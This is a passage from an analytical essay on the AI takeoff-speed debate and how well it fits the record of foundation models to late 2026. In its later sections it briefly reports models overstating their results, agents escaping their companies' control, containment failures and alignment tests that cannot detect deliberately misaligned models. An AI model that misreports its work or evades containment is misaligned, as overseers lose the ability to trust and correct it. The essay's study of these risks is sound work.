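The community also grew up largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. As a result, the community probably had too few economists and political scientists who might have questioned the assumption of a single winner. Hanson, an economist, did question it, but he was one of very few. The emphasis on technical problems outlasted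 the early period. Lazar and Nelson still judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023).

Before 2000, AI risk was discussed mostly by transhumanists such as the Extropians. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential risk from AI, dates the start of formal research to the 2000s. It quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and later compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Tomasik took SIAI's ideas seriously after discovering them in 2006 but was embarrassed to mention the institute because the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

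This stigma probably affected who joined the field. People who expected an abrupt takeoff had more reason to put up with the embarrassment than people who expected decades of visible progress, who could wait until the subject became respectable. The early field would then have consisted mostly of people who believed in a hard takeoff, even if that belief did not affect what they studied.

The transhumanists' idea of their own role may have added to this. An Extropian coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity, but the word came to mean an activist who tried to bring one about. A small group can imagine building a single seed AI, but it has much less to do in a transition that spreads through the whole economy.

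A person's view of history may also shape both their forecast and their research. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements over the history of technological change rather than over the technologies themselves. Hanson saw history as a series of economic transitions in which knowledge leaks between competitors. That view would lead him to expect many winners and, independently, to recommend property law and insurance.

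### Rival explanations

The lack of capable AI systems explains much of the early preference for theory. In 2003 nobody could have tested a safety method on a system that understood language, whatever they believed about takeoff. When deep learning produced better systems to experiment on, people with very different forecasts moved towards machine learning at about the same time. MIRI itself published an agenda on machine learning in 2016, the year of Christiano's essay on prosaic alignment. But the lack of capable systems explains only the choice between theory and experiment. Hanson's proposals for liability and Hibbard's draft regulation didn't need a capable AI either, so something else must explain why SIAI studied a self-modifying agent rather than liability or regulation.

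Training explains some of the difference, since an economist wrote about markets and people who enjoyed logic wrote about proofs. But Hibbard was a scientist and chose regulation. Christiano knew enough mathematics to work on the Löbian obstacle with MIRI's researchers, yet he concluded that most people should study machine learning. He believed that progress would be gradual and that general AI might need no new ideas. Both beliefs led him to that conclusion, and we can't tell from his case how much each one mattered.

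Small budgets explain why SIAI could not study everything, but they explain less about which subjects it chose. A policy paper costs no more than a proof, and SIAI published long essays on both technical and political subjects.

Distrust of government best explains the institute's opposition to regulation, since most of Yudkowsky's objections in 2001 did not depend on the speed of takeoff. MIRI's later history supports this explanation, because it now wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development. Hanson had also expected strict regulation if most people came to believe in foom. Fear of a hard takeoff can therefore be a reason to involve governments or to work without them.

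A lack of experimental systems and a shortage of money also shaped early research, which leaves the framing a smaller but still important role. The framing explains why so much early theory concerned one agent that rewrites itself without supervision, and why researchers wanted to finish the theory before anyone built the agent. The other two factors don't explain either choice.

### Leaving visible problems to others

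Defenders of the early agendas can reply that neglecting a soft takeoff was sensible even if one was likely. Buck Shlegeris made this case in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). He argued that in a fast takeoff, the danger of AI taking over never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote, so the people already worried about it will do most of the alignment research that ever happens. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker, commercially important systems, and companies assign large numbers of people to work on them.

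Preparing for a hard takeoff can be the better choice even if one is unlikely. Suppose the specialists can do 100 years of work in total. In a hard takeoff nobody else contributes, while in a soft one industry later adds 10,000 years. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total, an extra year is worth about a hundred times as much in the hard takeoff. Someone who gave a hard takeoff only a 10 per cent chance would still expect about eleven times as much benefit from preparing for it as from preparing for a soft one.

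The calculation treats early and late work as interchangeable, but they may not be. Some research takes a fixed time no matter how many people work on it. If a theory needs eleven years to develop and takeoff lasts ten, researchers who start when takeoff begins will finish a year late. Treaties and new institutions can take just as long, which is a reason to start early on some soft-takeoff problems too.

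Companies also work mainly on problems that cost them money. A firm will try to fix an assistant that ignores instructions, because customers will complain. The same firm may profit from replacing its workers and managers with AI, so it has little reason to prevent gradual disempowerment. Such problems would stay neglected in a slow takeoff, however visible they became. For a slow takeoff, Shlegeris advised predicting which parts of the alignment problem others would miss and working on those. A researcher following that advice could leave simple reward hacking to industry, but would have less reason to ignore competition between firms and states.

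Society may change so much during a slow takeoff that early plans for governing AI no longer apply, which is a reason to postpone work on institutions. Dafoe expected detailed blueprints to fail and recommended training experts instead. But that training also has to begin before leaders need the experts' advice.

The evidence is mixed on whether the early neglect was deliberate. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord explicitly considered what different takeoff speeds implied for action at the time. Bostrom suggested the same year that activists might plan mostly for cases in which governments remained unaware, even if those cases were less likely. But in 2001 Yudkowsky had described an ultrarapid takeoff as the most likely scenario, so SIAI's original agenda followed from his forecast rather than from a judgement about what others would neglect.

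Some researchers assumed a fast takeoff without realising it. Shlegeris wrote that even after the arguments for a slow takeoff had mostly persuaded him, he kept misunderstanding colleagues who held that view because he was still "implicitly assuming fast takeoffs". He had thought that only people worried about alignment would come up with iterated amplification. Once he pictured a slow takeoff, he expected ordinary developers to use simple versions of it anyway, and he came to see Christiano's work more as an attempt to find the limits of what they would do.

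## How well the framing fits the record of foundation models

For most of the takeoff debate, there was nothing resembling a takeoff to study. Companies have since released a long series of foundation models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. AI is still much worse than people at some kinds of work, so the record to December 2026 covers at most the beginning of a takeoff. That is already enough to test some of the old forecasts, and on several points neither "hard" nor "soft" describes what happened.

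### Sixteen months in mathematics

In July 2025, the month Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano, the best models could earn a gold medal in a mathematics contest for school pupils. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the proof came from work with an unreleased version of Claude. In this one field, AI went in sixteen months from the level of a gifted teenager to a result that no professional had been able to prove. That is more than a hundred times as long as Vinge's hundred hours but far short of decades, and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

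Most forecasters expected much less. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time.

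| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
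| First solution of an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Errors were smaller over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, which forecasters underestimated by 20 percentage points.

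These errors don't show that progress jumped. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. By Barnett's definition, progress was therefore continuous for anyone who extrapolated from 2024 and discontinuous for anyone who used a longer period. Barnett had pointed out this weakness in his definition.

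Test scores can also make steady improvement look sudden. Todd admitted he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. If a model's score doubles every six months, it goes from 1 to 8 per cent in a year and a half, which hardly anyone notices, and then to 64 per cent in the next year and a half.

The effect on the economy has been much smaller. Todd found no large changes in total output or employment, as he and most forecasters had predicted. In 2018 Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky answered that laws and bureaucracy would keep weaker systems from having much effect on economic statistics. So far the record favours Yudkowsky on this point, since AI can prove famous theorems and world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. The record favours Christiano on where general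 AI would come from. He expected it to come from a heavily funded industry with fierce competition, and it has not come from a neglected prototype like the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

Mathematics also shows that the time AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence has no clear starting point. Bostrom measured it from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult. Foundation models passed that level at some tasks years ago and still haven't reached it at others, so two people could agree on every fact about AI and still date the start of takeoff five years apart.

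### A seven-month jump

The best-documented candidate for a discontinuity is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at attacking software that, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to selected organisations so they could secure their own systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, for example by using a programming mistake to take over the machine.

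The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

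Seven months of progress is tiny compared with the ten clearest jumps in AI Impacts' survey, each equal to more than a century of ordinary progress. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. He adds that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself, and that Mythos had crossed a threshold at which its skills became frightening.

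That last point matters most for safety. Capabilities can improve smoothly and still cross a threshold between one release and the next. Anthropic changed how it released a model because of what the model could do, and would have had to do so whether the model arrived on trend or seven months early.

Easy tests nearly concealed the jump. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, and some observers concluded that the two were about equal. (Others had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.) The difference became obvious only when researchers had harder tests. The AI companies' plans rely on evaluating each model before the next one, so they depend on somebody having written a test that the new model cannot already pass.

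### Three months behind the leader

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it independently of the company that made it. The gap between these models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of concentration. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each important open-weight model with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

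The lag between closed and open models has varied without any clear trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

Hanson's predictions fit this record well. He expected knowledge to leak between competitors and doubted that a leader would stay much more than a year ahead. Since 2024 AI has taken over a growing share of AI research, and if that gave the leader a compounding advantage, the gap between it and its competitors should have widened. It hasn't so far, at least among models that the public can use.

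A constant lag could still become dangerous if progress sped up. Suppose AI's abilities, on some measure, double every four months. A company with a three-month lead is then about 1.7 times ahead of its rival. If abilities doubled every month, the same lead would put it eight times ahead. Bostrom accounts for this by comparing the length of takeoff with the gap between competitors. On his reasoning, today's gaps are reassuring only if takeoff takes years.

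Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model for six months before releasing it, a competitor that appears three months behind is really nine months behind.

### What the public can see

Years of public releases have given people more warning than Vinge's earthquake or Yudkowsky's basement project would have. Hundreds of millions of people have used successive versions of these systems and seen them improve. But public releases reliably show how capable the most advanced models are only if companies release those models soon after building them.

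In November 2026 Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and said that many of their colleagues no longer believed such models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been hard or even impossible to contain. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

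Some researchers had expected this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

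The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in twelve interviews, was that a company would help its competitors by selling them such a model. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of chips, since a company cannot use the same chip to serve customers and to run experiments. Ten cited the need for money as a reason against expecting secrecy. One startup founder argued that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing revenue.

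Keeping models internal would affect concentration too. One interviewee expected companies to withhold their strongest models, partly because rivals can train on a released model's answers to copy some of its skill. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, open-weight developers would lose one of their ways to keep up, and outsiders could no longer compare models to see whether any developer was pulling away. A transition that lasted several years could then be a hard takeoff for everyone except the few thousand employees who saw it happen gradually.

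### How much AI research does AI do?

Recursive self-improvement has changed more than any other part of the old debate from a thought experiment into something people try to measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power.

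For the first measure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records in July. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model graded the result on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

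The 26 per cent figure is best treated as approximate because an AI company's own AI graded its own contribution. The rise over six months is more informative, provided the grading stayed consistent.

The share of research work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If AI finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would take 74 per cent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. AI's share of the work could therefore rise steadily while most of the acceleration came at the very end, when companies removed the last people from the process.

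*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes companies under pressure to hand AI development over to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. People still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but in one Anthropic project AI agents designed every experiment. Human reviewers look at about 50 records of agents' work a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. The leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without people in 2027 or 2028.

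By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of AI abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

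Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true under a definition this broad, because AI's help may only be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. More frequent releases don't prove faster progress either, since a company can spread the same improvement across more models.

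Anthropic and DeepMind also measured different things, with Anthropic measuring the share of work that AI leads and DeepMind measuring how fast AI abilities rise. For Anthropic, the closest equivalent to DeepMind's measure comes from METR, a group that tests AI models. Pistillo and colleagues summarise METR's findings as showing that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI research assistants were likely contributing.

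AI may help most with well-specified tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

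One test of one method can't establish how inventive these models are, but it does show why the pace of discovery may not change even when models lead a quarter of a laboratory's tasks. Most research work is implementation, which a machine can do from a good description, and the bottleneck may be finding ideas worth implementing.

How much this matters depends on whether progress comes from better algorithms or from more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated recent growth in AI's abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. If algorithms do matter this much, AI that improves them can drive progress without waiting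 for new chip factories, and outsiders who judge progress by counting chips will miss much of it. But human and AI researchers both need computing power to test ideas, and Kaplan still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Models of a continuous takeoff

Several researchers have tried to forecast the effect of this feedback. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that contains no jumps. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

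Davidson measures the gap in effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. As AI becomes more useful, investors pay for more chips, and AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms. Both raise effective compute, which produces more capable AI. Crossing the gap would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

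He gave even odds that takeoff would last less than three years, with about a 10 per cent chance of less than three months and 20 per cent of more than ten years. He expected superintelligence within another year after that, mainly because a company could run so many AI researchers. Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running a copy, so a company that has just trained the first AI capable of replacing its researchers might be able to run 100 million of them on a tenth of its machines. Even if doubling the efficiency of AI software had by then become a hundred times harder and took four million researcher-years, 100 million researchers working perfectly in parallel would need about two weeks.

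Davidson distinguished what AI can do from what people use it for. He tentatively expected businesses to take about ten years to adopt abilities that AI had gained in three, because organisations change slowly and workers resist. The present combination of AI results on famous theorems and an ordinary economy fits that distinction better than either "hard" or "soft" takeoff.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (Davidson, 2024), the transcript of a September 2023 talk, lists what might prevent the acceleration: new ideas become harder to find, developers have to retrain models from scratch, and experiments need expensive computers. Davidson thought none was decisive and that software might improve ten times as fast once AI could do all AI research. He advised companies to watch for early signs by tracking the pace of software progress and testing whether AI could do research by itself.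 Anthropic's 2026 measurements are close to what he recommended.

Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson later joined, summarised the software part of the argument in one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. The simplest case assumes that the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort accumulates twice as fast.

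At *r* = 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much new research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, the research required less than doubles, and each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, the research required more than doubles, and progress slows even though machines do all the research. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

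| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |

This improves on Bostrom's equation, because economists can estimate *r* from records of how much research went into an algorithm and how much more efficient it became. But a value above 1 does not imply a hard takeoff. At 1.2, software would be heading for an explosion, but a thousandfold gain would still take three years. Economists also cannot tell from past records whether *r* stays the same as software approaches its limits, or what happens when 100 million researchers have to share the same computers for experiments.

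The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its later model, from December 2025, separates automating coding from automating "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Automating coding alone speeds up research only to a limited extent. In the model, takeoff becomes very fast if better taste helps AI improve its own taste so that each doubling is quicker than the last. This is the condition *r* above 1, applied to research taste. Epoch AI's October test suggests that taste is still the weak point.

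Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events. In February they found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and in July they revised that to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last about eighteen months, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Leaving aside any acceleration from automated research, they expected it to take somewhat longer because the supply of chips and researchers would grow more slowly. *AI 2027* has been more accurate than most forecasts, although people had criticised it as wildly aggressive. However, they could grade only predictions about the period before the takeoff that the scenario is about.

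### What AI researchers expect

Interviews by Field and colleagues show that the old idea has spread well beyond the mailing lists. Eleven of the 25 participants worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a research project, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. They differed on what would happen after that, and people at the companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

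The sample leans towards people already interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and asked participants to recommend others. So the 20 out of 25 can't be taken to represent the whole profession. The gap between companies and universities is also hard to interpret. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but people who expect an intelligence explosion may be more likely to join companies.

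Participants used "takeoff", "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" in fairly similar ways, which would have surprised Barnett. One reason may be that the interviewers defined each term when it first came up. They defined an intelligence explosion as accelerating growth combined with a point after which the process no longer needs people, and nearly everyone was willing to discuss this as the natural consequence of automating AI research. Participants disagreed about when it would happen and how quickly. They also disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them, though almost all wanted companies to disclose more.

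### Smooth progress and the first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares revived the dispute over sudden jumps in ability with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's central story, a company runs a new model overnight on famous mathematical problems, using a huge number of chips, and the model becomes capable of plotting against its makers before anyone has studied it. Critics including Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher Will MacAskill objected that the book's argument depends on such a jump but does little to show that one would happen. They said that if abilities grow gradually, developers will meet weaker versions of each problem and can learn from them.

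The book answers that smooth progress so far doesn't remove the first critical try. It divides history into the time before an AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Researchers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. However small the steps between models, one of them crosses that boundary, and a method that worked on every earlier model won't have been tested on one that could gain from defeating the method.

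This reply is correct, but it shows only that there is a first try. The critics are right that small steps would make that try more like the tests before it. The story also makes the conclusion seem to depend more on a jump than the argument about before and after requires.

Events since the book appeared partly support each side. The critics expected lesser failures to come first, and they did. Pistillo and colleagues date the first real incidents in which companies temporarily lost control of AI agents to 2026, and all the leading companies had them. None was a catastrophe, and each was a chance to correct something, which a weekend-long takeoff would not have allowed.

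But the authors worried that success with weaker systems would not carry over, and there are signs of that too. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety schemes would then "sort of go out the window". This could happen even if capabilities improved smoothly the whole way.

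Gradual progress let researchers discover by experiment that their tests fail, using systems that could not yet overpower anyone. They now need time to build better tests. The transition has so far been continuous, competitive and largely public, but in September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".
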